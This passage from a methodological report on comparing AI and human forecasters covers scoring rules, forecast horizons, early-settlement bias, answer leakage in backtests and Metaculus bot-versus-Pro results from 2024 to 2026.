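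Murphy's split doesn't fix this either. Uncertainty is 0.25 for both sets, and the whole difference between the two perfect forecasters appears as resolution, 0.2025 on the easy set and 0.04 on the hard one. Resolution depends on the questions as well as the forecaster's ability, because nobody can separate likely events from unlikely ones by more than their actual chances differ.

A forecast that is off by 15 percentage points from the true chance adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score on either set. If evaluators knew the true chances, they could subtract the difficulty and compare the errors directly. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is meant to approximate this.

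### What "true chance" means

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that the ideal answer to a forecasting question is a probability, q, but we observe only one outcome drawn from it. Suppose 70% is the right forecast for every question in a set, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

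It's also unclear whether an event has a single true chance. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, yet a person who hasn't looked should say 50%. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) treats the world as partly random and describes forecasters as sampling from a pool of available information that grows over time. For scoring, q is best understood as the probability that an ideal forecaster would give with the information available when the forecast was made.

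On this definition, new information changes the difficulty of a question. Suppose an election looks like an even contest, and then a very good poll moves the chance to either 10% or 90%. The best expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A forecaster who has seen the poll has an easier task than one who hasn't, even though the question is worded the same.

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) control for differences in available information by giving every AI model the same packet of news and market prices. Comparisons between AI systems and people can rarely do this. In the 2024 round of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues prepared the questions ten days before the forecasts were due, to leave time for the human surveys, and released them to AI teams 24 hours before the deadline. A person who answered early and never returned to the question would have had older news than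 the AI systems. An evaluator should therefore record when each forecaster answered and which sources they could consult.

A question can be difficult in this sense and still be a poor test of forecasters. A coin toss has the highest possible difficulty, but research doesn't help anyone predict it. Bosse and colleagues instead call a question difficult if more intelligence and effort keep improving the expected score. They used AI research agents to write 1,499 questions and checked whether stronger models did better on them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, where lower is better. Since 29% of the questions settled Yes, always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.207. In a separate experiment, splitting questions into sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. A set can't show who is better if strong and weak forecasters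 all score about the same on it. The events in such a set may be close to coin tosses, or so obvious that everyone gets them right.

### How the deadline changes the difficulty

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each month until it happens. A forecaster who knows this has to predict whether it will happen before a deadline.

| Deadline | Chance of Yes | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
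| 1 month | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 3 months | 14% | 0.122 |
| 6 months | 26% | 0.195 |
| 1 year | 46% | 0.248 |
| 2 years | 71% | 0.207 |
| 5 years | 95% | 0.044 |

The chance for one year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The forecaster's expected score is five times as high on the one-year question as on the one-month question, although they know the same thing about the event. On one-year questions like this, they would barely do better than someone who always says 50%. If an AI system had answered the one-month questions and a person the one-year questions, the AI system would seem far better even if both knew the monthly chance.

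A later deadline doesn't always make a question harder. If an event is almost certain to happen within five years, asking whether it will happen by then can be slightly easier than asking whether it will happen within a month. So an evaluator can't correct for how far ahead questions were asked by allowing a fixed number of points per month.

Schuler and colleagues argue that a given question generally gets easier as it approaches settlement, because more and better information arrives, though they note that forecasters can be overwhelmed by information or distracted by noise. In the example, if the event hasn't happened after eleven months, the chance of a "yes" on the one-year question has fallen from 46% to 5%, and the expected score from that point is 0.0475.

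### Reporting skill by lead time

Weather services score forecasts separately for each lead time, such as one day or two days ahead, and plot skill against lead time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, tracks the lead time at which its forecasts' skill falls to a fixed level, so it can measure progress in extra hours or days of useful forecasts. The best reference forecast also changes with lead time. Tomorrow's weather often resembles today's, so persistence, which forecasts no change, is hard to beat a day ahead, while the long-run average is usually the better reference two weeks ahead.

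A similar table for AI and human forecasters could look like this, with invented figures. The reference is the base rate for each horizon. To keep the example simple, the base rate is equally hard to beat in both question sets.

| Planned horizon | Reference score | AI questions | AI score | AI skill | Human questions | Human score | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | 0.10 | 300 | 0.080 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.070 | 0.30 |
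| 1 to 6 months | 0.18 | 150 | 0.162 | 0.10 | 150 | 0.144 | 0.20 |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.24 | 50 | 0.228 | 0.05 | 300 | 0.204 | 0.15 |

The people are more skilful at every horizon, but the AI system has the better average over its 500 questions (0.119, compared with 0.173 for the people) because it mostly answered short-range questions and the people mostly answered long-range ones. The table should include the number of questions in each row, because a few dozen are too few for a precise estimate.

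This table only removes differences in how far ahead the questions were asked. Within the one-month row, one set of questions could still consist of near-certainties and the other of close contests.

### Early settlement

The rows of such a table should use the planned horizon, because the actual time to settlement depends on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether some event will happen within a year, and each event again has a 5% chance of happening per month. After three months, about 143 of the questions will have settled, all as Yes, because a question can't settle as No until the year is over.

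A perfect forecaster, who said 46% on every question, scores (1 − 0.46)² = 0.29 on the questions settled so far, all of which resolved Yes. Someone who always said 50% does better, with 0.25, and someone who always said 90% does better still, with 0.01. At the end of the year, when about 460 questions have settled Yes and 540 No, the perfect forecaster scores 0.25 and the overconfident one who said 90% scores 0.44.

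*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) demonstrates the effect with a simulated perfect forecaster and 100,000 events. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. At the first nine, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The bias disappeared only when every deadline had passed.

Lehmann found the same effect in real data from Metaculus, covering 435,259 forecasts on all 2,018 yes/no questions that had settled by August 2024. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had planned settlement dates after the data were collected. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large shift from so few questions, and it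 could make a well-calibrated forecaster look underconfident about change. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

The direction of the bias depends on the wording. A question about whether a minister will stay in office all year can settle early only as No. Early settlement can leak answers as well as distort scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so anyone who knew in 2025 that the question had settled could deduce that the answer was No. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one AI test set and at least 10% in another had settled early in this way.

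Choosing questions by their planned closing dates solves this problem. An evaluator working in December 2026 could score every question that was due to close by the end of November, including those that settled early. The evaluator has to wait to score questions with 2027 deadlines, even if they have already settled. Questions can be grouped into cohorts with similar opening dates and planned horizons. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend the equivalent rule that every possible answer must be checkable at the time of evaluation.

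Counting unsettled questions as No doesn't solve the problem, because after three months it would make 14% the best forecast on the one-year questions, and forecasters who said 46% would seem to have exaggerated. A better way to get early results is to ask at the start for probabilities for shorter periods. Lehmann discusses the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which give probabilities for a 30-year period and so can't be fully evaluated until 2038. If the survey had published a probability for each year, evaluators could already score the years that have passed. Likewise, a forecast of 5% a month implies a 14% chance by the end of the third month, and an evaluator can score it then.

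In the original ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues scored each forecast on an unsettled market question by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This keeps questions that settle slowly in the sample, but it leaves out the difficulty term. If a forecaster and the crowd both say 46%, the forecaster scores 0 while the question is open, and then 0.29 if it settles Yes or 0.21 if it settles No. An average over settled and unsettled questions therefore depends on how many have settled, so evaluators should report the two groups separately.

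Measuring the horizon backwards from the date a question actually settled reintroduces the same bias. Suppose an event in the example happens at the end of the third month. A forecast made one month earlier had ten months left to run, and the right probability was 40%, which scores 0.36. An evaluator who files it under "one month before settlement" groups it with forecasts whose deadlines really were a month away, for which the right probability was 5%. The two ways of counting agree for events with fixed dates, such as elections and football matches.

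### Forecasters who update

People and AI systems can often revise a forecast while the question is open, so the evaluator has to decide which version counts. The simplest choice is to score the forecast that stood on a single date. Good Judgment used the day before the election for its Senate score. *Hindcast* (2026), a test that replays old prediction markets, uses the day before each market closes or the last day of its archive, whichever is earlier. Using a single date makes the horizon clear but leaves out all earlier forecasts. A score on *Hindcast* therefore shows little about how well a system would have forecast the same events three months ahead.

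Forecasting tournaments usually average scores over days instead. If f(t) is the forecast standing on day t and o is the outcome, the ordinary daily average is the mean of (f(t) − o)² over the days when the forecaster had a forecast in place. Schuler and colleagues point out that forecasters can improve this score by waiting to forecast, because the difficult early days then don't count.

There are two obvious ways to fill the missing days. The mean daily Brier score gives a late starter the average score of the forecasters who were active on each missing day. A stricter version, which Schuler and colleagues call the ignorance-prior score, gives the score for equal probabilities, which is 0.25 on a yes/no question. Their preferred rule also fills the gaps with 0.25 but gives later days more weight:

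time-weighted score = sum of w(t)(f(t) − o)² ÷ sum of w(t).

In the simplest version, the weight w(t) is the day number, so day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves Yes. An early forecaster says 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five. A late forecaster joins on day six and also says 90%. The forecasters active on the first five days average 0.20.

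| Scoring method | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Last day only | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Average over days with a forecast | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Missing days get the others' average | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| Missing days get 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Missing days get 0.25, later days count more | 0.051 | 0.075 |

The two forecasters gave identical forecasts on every day they both took part, but the ordinary average makes the late forecaster look far better. The other averages all favour the early forecaster, by different amounts.

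Schuler and colleagues justify giving the most weight to the easiest days by arguing that a mistake made with good information is stronger evidence about a forecaster's skill than one made with little information, and that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first. They tested the rules on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, and recommend the linear weights partly because that rule gave superforecasters better scores than the alternatives did. That result isn't conclusive, since any rule that penalises missing days will also favour people who take part often, as superforecasters tend to.

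The time-weighted score gives too much weight to late forecasts for a reader who wants early warning. Daily scores also reward frequent updating as well as accuracy. A program can update its forecasts on hundreds of questions every night, while a person with a job may look at each question twice. Updating often is a real advantage of AI, but it is different from better judgement. To separate the two, an evaluator could collect forecasts from both sides on the same dates, for example 90, 30 and 7 days before the planned closing date, and report a score for each date.

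### Evidence on AI and human accuracy by horizon

The most direct evidence comes from Prophet Arena, a test that Yang and colleagues run on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. They compared the Brier scores of AI models and the market price at different times before settlement. Both improved as settlement approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market far ahead of settlement, but less accurate close to it. Yang and colleagues think that the models are good at combining broad background knowledge and that traders react faster to breaking news.

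The overall scores don't show this pattern. On 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of about 0.006. Those figures leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when access to live information matters more than reasoning. If the test had included more last-minute forecasts, the market would probably have scored better than GPT-5, even with no change in the ability of either.

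Yang and colleagues' result is limited evidence about people. The models could see the market prices, so their lead at long range shows that they could improve on those prices, but not that they could have beaten traders without seeing them. The models also relied on news collected by a single search agent, which may explain some of their slowness near settlement. Sports made up 76% of the events, so the results may not apply to political questions asked a year ahead.

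The forecast horizon can also change how AI systems rank. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the task scored 56.4 at short horizons and 52.3 at long ones, while the general-purpose model GLM-5.3 scored 48.9 and 57.4. Higher scores are better. The trained model leads overall, but if the overall score were a simple average of the task scores, GLM-5.3 would lead on any test with fewer than about 40% short-horizon tasks.

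Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 30 models to forecast quantities such as disease cases and house prices, giving a range of values with probabilities attached. Their scoring rule in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. On simulated worlds from a strategy game, the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest horizon, so more capable models tended to do better. At the longest horizon it was −0.42, so they tended to do worse. On 1,339 local measles seasons from before the vaccine, the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty.

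The problem arises when growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. More capable models detect the growth and raise their highest estimates to follow it, so those estimates are far too high when the growth ends. In simulated epidemics the correlation was −0.62, but it was 0.61 when Merrill and colleagues replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth and kept the same kind of crash. Influenza, which rises less steeply, didn't show the reversal either. Telling the models what the data were helped in some cases, including COVID-19, but not with hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

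An ordinary yes/no test would miss this. Two models may give the same probability of more than 1,000 cases, and so get the same Brier score, while one puts the realistic maximum at 5,000 and the other at 500,000. On the strategy-game questions, the more capable models had better Brier scores at long range. Merrill and colleagues did not test people, who may make the same mistake, so their results don't show that humans are better at long horizons. But they do show that a good Brier score on questions a few weeks ahead is poor evidence of how well an AI system forecasts quantities at long range.

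The large comparisons with expert forecasters reveal less about the effect of forecast horizon than their design might suggest. ForecastBench collects forecasts on each dataset question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, but the human and AI scores that Karger and colleagues report for the 2024 round combine the horizons from 7 to 180 days. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new AI system enters a preliminary leaderboard about 10 days after it submits forecasts and the main one after 50 days, so none of its 90-day dataset forecasts can have settled by either date. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the questions settled so far are mostly short-range, and the institute's timetable supports the objection. Wilson reports that Pros led the bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 season, but this is an average over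 the season's questions and can't show whether the lead depends on horizon.

There is therefore very little evidence about how the best AI systems compare with the best people at forecasting more than about six months ahead. Waiting can't fully solve this, because AI systems change faster than long-range questions settle. One-year live forecasts from a model released in 2026 can't have settled by December 2026. The three-year forecasts that superforecasters made for ForecastBench in July 2024 come due in July 2027, but the AI forecasts from the same round came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

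## Check how the questions were selected and whether answers leaked

Researchers who can't wait years for answers often run a backtest, in which they ask an AI system to forecast already settled questions from what was known on a chosen past date. Unlike in a live tournament, where nobody knows the answers when forecasts are due, the researchers already know them, they appear on web pages, and the AI system may have learned them in training. The system's score therefore depends partly on how well the researchers kept the answers from it.

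People can't easily take a backtest because they remember what happened, so the human scores in these studies come from forecasts people made while the questions were still open. The AI system answered the same questions months later. Researchers can also try many versions of an AI system on the same settled questions and publish the best result, which isn't possible in a live tournament.

### Three ways for answers to leak

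Paleka and colleagues describe three main ways answers can leak, and the first is through training data. A language model learns from text collected up to a date called its knowledge cutoff, and researchers usually test it on later events. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model may be out of date, and don't guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data included later text, because the press was already discussing a possible November meeting in October and the exact day could have been a guess.

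Answers can also leak through search results. Search engines can restrict results to pages from before a given date, but publishers often edit a page without changing its date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result, dated 14 January 2024, mentioned the prize. Even if every date were accurate, the way a present-day search engine ranks old pages could reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

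Answers can leak in a third way, through the choice of questions. Questions that settled early can give their answers away, as explained above, and so can questions written after the event. Some researchers have AI models write questions from old news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset made this way asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly Yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It got more than 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. It got only 55% right on Metaculus questions.

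The most thorough measurement of search leakage is *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026). For each of 393 settled Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened and had an AI model check about 100 of them. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

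Some of these leaks would be hard to filter out. A "related articles" box beside a 2016 article about North Korean missiles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page, marked as last updated in 2020, described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there had been none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 with pages that had major leaks or gave the answer. This gap probably overstates the effect of leaks on an ordinary backtest, because they chose questions for which Google had revealed the answer and gave the model only the leaking pages. Still, it is far larger than the gaps researchers usually report between AI systems and expert forecasters.

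### Why a good backtest may not mean good forecasting

A system can do well in a backtest without leaks and still be a poor forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give four reasons.

The AI system may be copying people's forecasts. Many test questions come from forecasting platforms, where people have published probabilities and explained their reasoning. If the system finds those pages, it can match the human crowd without any skill of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. Researchers who do this can give the system that forecast.

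A lucky gambler may also get the best score. Suppose hundreds of questions depend on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. Each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving Yes if the first candidate wins and a one-third chance if the second does. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 67% every time. The gambler scores about 0.22 if that candidate wins and 0.33 otherwise, which averages to a worse score of 0.28. But if a second gambler backs the other candidate, one of the two will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. More questions about the same period don't help, so Paleka and colleagues recommend several backtests with different starting dates.

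Test questions may cover a narrow range of topics. In the ForecastBench question bank that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflict and followed one of two templates, such as whether a country would have more riots than its recent average. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 were about sports. A good average score on such a set is weak evidence of skill at forecasting other topics, such as new laws.

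The scoring can also favour some kinds of skill over others. Suppose 50 questions each have a 50% chance of settling Yes and another 50 each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who says 5% on every rare-event question but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages 0.099. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster looks better, although predicting rare disasters may be worth much more to the person using the forecasts.

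### The 177-question claim

Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) presented a bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. It prompts GPT-4o to search for news, weigh the reasons on each side and give a probability. They tested it on 177 settled Metaculus questions and restricted its searches by date. The bot favoured the correct answer on 87.7% of the questions, and the Metaculus crowd did on 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

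The bot's raw forecasts were less accurate than the crowd's, with a Brier score of 0.0999 against 0.0952. The bot's score improved to 0.0934 after a statistical recalibration of its probabilities, but the crowd's forecasts were not recalibrated. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* suggests that a fair test would recalibrate both. FutureSearch builds AI forecasters, and it disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of FutureSearch's work obsolete.

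Some answers may also have leaked. One of the 177 questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, searched Google for the topic with a cutoff of 1 October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, so it may have excluded that article. But El Lahib and colleagues found that such tags aren't always accurate.

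Danny Halawi, lead author on an earlier study of AI forecasting, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as Speaker of the US House, a post he took at the end of October 2023, so its training data ran later than Phan and colleagues had assumed.

The new questions were probably harder, since the crowd's score was worse too. But the bot also went from about level with the crowd in the first test to 0.054 behind it in the second. Halawi's retest was informal and posted on social media, so it doesn't settle how good the bot was. Even without it, though, the original result is too weak to support the word "superhuman".

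### The AIA Forecaster

The *AIA Forecaster* report, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a more careful backtest. On 498 questions from the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 (lower is better). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The AIA system also recalibrates its forecasts, but here the researchers tried the same correction on the superforecasters' forecasts, and the AI system still scored better.

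The researchers used an AI judge to look for leaks in the search results, and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. Only 16 of its 81 warnings were correct, and it missed nine leaks. They estimated from these checks that about 1.65% of all search results leaked later information. When they removed every forecast with a warning, the score of a simplified version of the system rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. When they instead replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five warnings, the score rose to 0.1166.

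These checks suggest that obvious leaks don't explain the result, but they leave some doubt. The judge missed about a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample, and removing flagged forecasts doesn't correct for the leaks it missed. A small share of leaked search results can also affect a much larger share of questions. If a system used ten search results per question and each had an independent 1.65% chance of containing a leak, about 15% of questions would have at least one. The report also gives both October 2023 and May 2024 as the cutoff for o3, the model behind the system. The later date is only about seven weeks before the ForecastBench questions.

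The same researchers found a much worse case of leakage when they tried other models in their system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.108 on a set of prediction-market questions, better than the market price's 0.111. But the researchers called this apparent success a "mirage" because 17% of the model's news searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions.

They also ran a live test, which ruled out leakage. The system's score of 0.1002 on 64 markets, mentioned at the start, came from this test. The market price scored 0.1111 on the same markets, but the sample was too small to show which was better. The test had no superforecasters, so it can't confirm the backtest's result against them. It also covered only markets that closed within 11 days of the first forecasts.

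The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market in a backtest on a much larger set of market questions, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111. The set had 1,610 questions, made by asking about 322 markets on five dates each. Leakage would normally help the AI system, so it is unlikely to explain this loss. The AIA Forecaster was a strong system for 2025, but these results don't establish that it was better than superforecasters or markets.

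### Why researchers still run backtests

Backtests are fast and can be much larger than live tests. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus ran a live tournament with 402 questions, and its Pros answered 122 of them. A backtest can include well over a thousand questions and give results for a new model within days, before the model is obsolete.

Researchers can also repeat a backtest and change one thing at a time. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,417 questions, with about 10,000 saved web pages for each. When AI agents did their own research in this archive, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143 (lower is better). When both models got the same research summaries instead, Opus scored 0.153 and Gemini 0.141. Opus's lead therefore seems to have come from better research rather than better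 judgement of the evidence. A live tournament can't easily separate research from judgement, because the news changes between attempts.

The saved pages also guard against leaks, since nobody can update a frozen copy. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such snapshots over date-restricted searches. However, they note that FutureSearch's version, which Liptay and colleagues use, ranks the saved pages with a live search engine, so later events can still influence which pages appear first.

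A frozen archive doesn't remove answers from a model's training data. The questions used by Liptay and colleagues date from October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, seemed to know about later events. The safest rule is to use only questions about events after a model's release, because its training data can't include them. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff may also be enough. Either rule leaves few questions for the newest models, and most of those are short-range. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench as a continually updated test because newer models' training data already extended past the dates of the questions in earlier, fixed tests.

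Writing questions automatically makes it easier to replace the old ones. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write questions before the events, which avoids the problem with the Detroit question. The agents turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions, and other agents rejected those that seemed trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, leaving the 1,499 questions described earlier. AI agents later settled these too, and an expert checked 100 of the results. Two had the wrong answer, and two more should have been annulled (withdrawn without an answer).

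Their filter may favour AI systems in a comparison with people. A question passed only if an AI agent was very confident that another agent could settle it from the web. Questions that depend on local knowledge or unpublished information are less likely to pass, and human experts may have their greatest advantage on those questions.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

One shortcut is to ask a model about events before its cutoff and tell it to pretend not to know what happened. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models. About 200 of its Metaculus questions had settled before any model's cutoff, and about 276 settled after all of them. Early forecasts by the Metaculus community scored 0.232 on the first group and 0.243 on the second, so the two groups were about equally hard for people. The models averaged 0.11 on the first group and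 0.24 on the second.

Telling the models to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. The researchers suspect that famous events are harder for a model to suppress because they appear so often in its training data.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step under the same instruction, about 98% of the reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. Models trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often but had a larger gap. A model can write a plausible argument from past cases and still give a probability that reflects the known outcome.

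### What to disclose about the questions

Readers can't judge a question set from its size alone. The 1,499 questions show what a useful disclosure looks like.

| What to disclose | Details for the questions by Bosse and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Source | 1,800 articles from one news database, 200 from another, and 500 company revenue forecasts |
| Dates | Written from 27 September to 2 October 2025, for settlement between 15 October and 31 December |
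| Filters | Top ratings from AI agents for quality and clarity, near-certainty that an agent could settle the question, and no duplicates |
| Later exclusions | Liptay and colleagues dropped 82 questions because of mismatched dates, ambiguity, doubtful answers or outcomes that were already knowable |
| Annulled questions | 5 annulled by the AI agents; about 4% should have been, judging by the expert's check, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus |
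| Settlement errors | About 5%, including missed annulments |
| Share settling Yes | 29% |
| Topic mix | 22.5% regulation and policy actions, 8% Gaza war diplomacy, 2% elections, and nine other groups |

Even a reasonable filter can change what a test measures. Researchers often drop questions that attracted few forecasters, to remove trivial ones. On the platform Manifold, more than half of the questions that settled each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. According to Paleka and colleagues, such a filter also removes many good questions, especially those that settle quickly.

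Researchers most need to explain exclusions that they made after seeing the forecasts. Suppose an AI system scores 0.10 on 100 questions, including five on which it gave 90% to the wrong answer and scored 0.81. If the researchers drop all five as ambiguous, the system's score improves to 0.063. They may be right about the wording, but they are more likely to look for ambiguity in questions that their system got wrong. They should therefore report who decided on each exclusion, whether those people had seen the forecasts, and the score with and without the excluded questions.

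## Put AI systems and people on the same questions

An unusual set of questions distorts the comparison less if the AI system and the people answer all the same ones. Neither side gets easier questions or a more helpful base rate, and dropping an ambiguous question removes it for both. The evaluator can then subtract one side's score from the other's on each question and average the differences, which is called a paired comparison.

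Suppose a question has a true chance q of settling Yes, the AI system forecasts a and a person forecasts h. Their expected Brier scores are q(1 − q) + (a − q)² and q(1 − q) + (h − q)², so the expected difference is

(a − q)² − (h − q)².

The difficulty term q(1 − q) cancels, and nobody has to estimate it.

Pairing also cancels much of the luck, because a surprising outcome hurts both forecasters' scores instead of just one. In the earlier example of two forecasters who say 70% and 60% when 70% is right, the better one's lead reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) after about 340 shared questions. With different questions, each forecaster would need to answer about 1,680, even if both sets were equally hard.

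*Foresight Arena* gives the variance of the difference between two Brier scores on one question as 4q(1 − q)(a − h)², where q is the probability of the event, a is the AI system's forecast and h is the person's. The noise therefore grows with the distance between the two forecasts. If the AI system always copies the person's forecast, the variance is zero, but the resulting tie is not evidence of skill.

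Comparing AI systems and people on the same questions can't show which would forecast better on other questions. If AI systems are better at finance and people are better at politics, the result depends on how many questions of each kind the set contains.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus makes its paired comparisons with the log score. Suppose three forecasters answer one question, and a third party who knows nothing says 50%.

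| Forecaster | Forecast of Yes | Peer score if Yes | Peer score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot team | 80% | +17.6 | −11.2 |
| Pro team | 90% | +35.3 | −115.1 |
| Third party | 50% | −52.9 | +126.3 |

Every column adds up to zero, because a Peer score measures a forecaster's lead over the others. If the answer is Yes, the bot team does worse than the Pros but still gets a positive score, because the third party does even worse.

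Peer scores from different tournaments are not comparable. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots of the spring 2026 season averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, while the Community Prediction averages 14.8 on the main Metaculus site. The bots earned their scores mostly against other bots, so these scores don't show that the best bots match the Metaculus crowd.

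A head-to-head score leaves out everyone except the two sides:

score = 100 × ln(p_bot ÷ p_pro),

where each p is the probability that side gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the bots score 100 × ln(0.80/0.90) = −11.8 if the answer is Yes and 100 × ln(0.20/0.10) = +69.3 if it is No. If the true chance of Yes is 90%, they should expect to lose by 3.7 points on average, and if it is 80%, they should expect to win by 4.4. On a numeric question, p is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that occurred.

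The ratio makes the scores fairly easy to interpret. An average of −1.25 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 79% instead of 80%, and an average of −20 to giving it about 65% instead of 80%.

### How Metaculus runs the comparison

In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, Metaculus opened a new question for bots every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. It asked 327 questions and later annulled 30 of them.

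Each week it picked some of the upcoming questions at random for the Pros, with a few limits to spread out their work. It picked 100 over the season and dropped one as ambiguous. Random selection matters because an organiser who chose by hand might favour questions that suit either careful human research or a fast program.

The Pros had three days to forecast in a private tournament that the bots couldn't see, and the bots answered at the end of that period. Metaculus used spot scores, which count only the forecasts standing when a question closes, so neither side gained by starting early.

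Metaculus merged each team's yes/no forecasts by taking the median, and its numeric forecasts by averaging the probability curves.

Choosing the bot team by results on questions the Pros didn't answer prevents a bias. Some bots near the top of any leaderboard are there partly through luck, and if the same questions decided both the team and the result, that luck would inflate the team's score. In the spring season, this method replaced two of the overall top ten bots, cassi and jonahSingerbot, with laertes and nostreambot. On the questions shared with the Pros, cassi and jonahSingerbot ranked fourth and sixth among the bots, while neither replacement made the top ten, so a team picked from the overall leaderboard would probably have looked better against the Pros.

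### Results from 2024 to 2026

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The Pros were ahead every time, but only slightly in 2026. The first four seasons show no clear trend, and a constant true gap of −15 falls within all four intervals. The change from −20.0 to −1.25 is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

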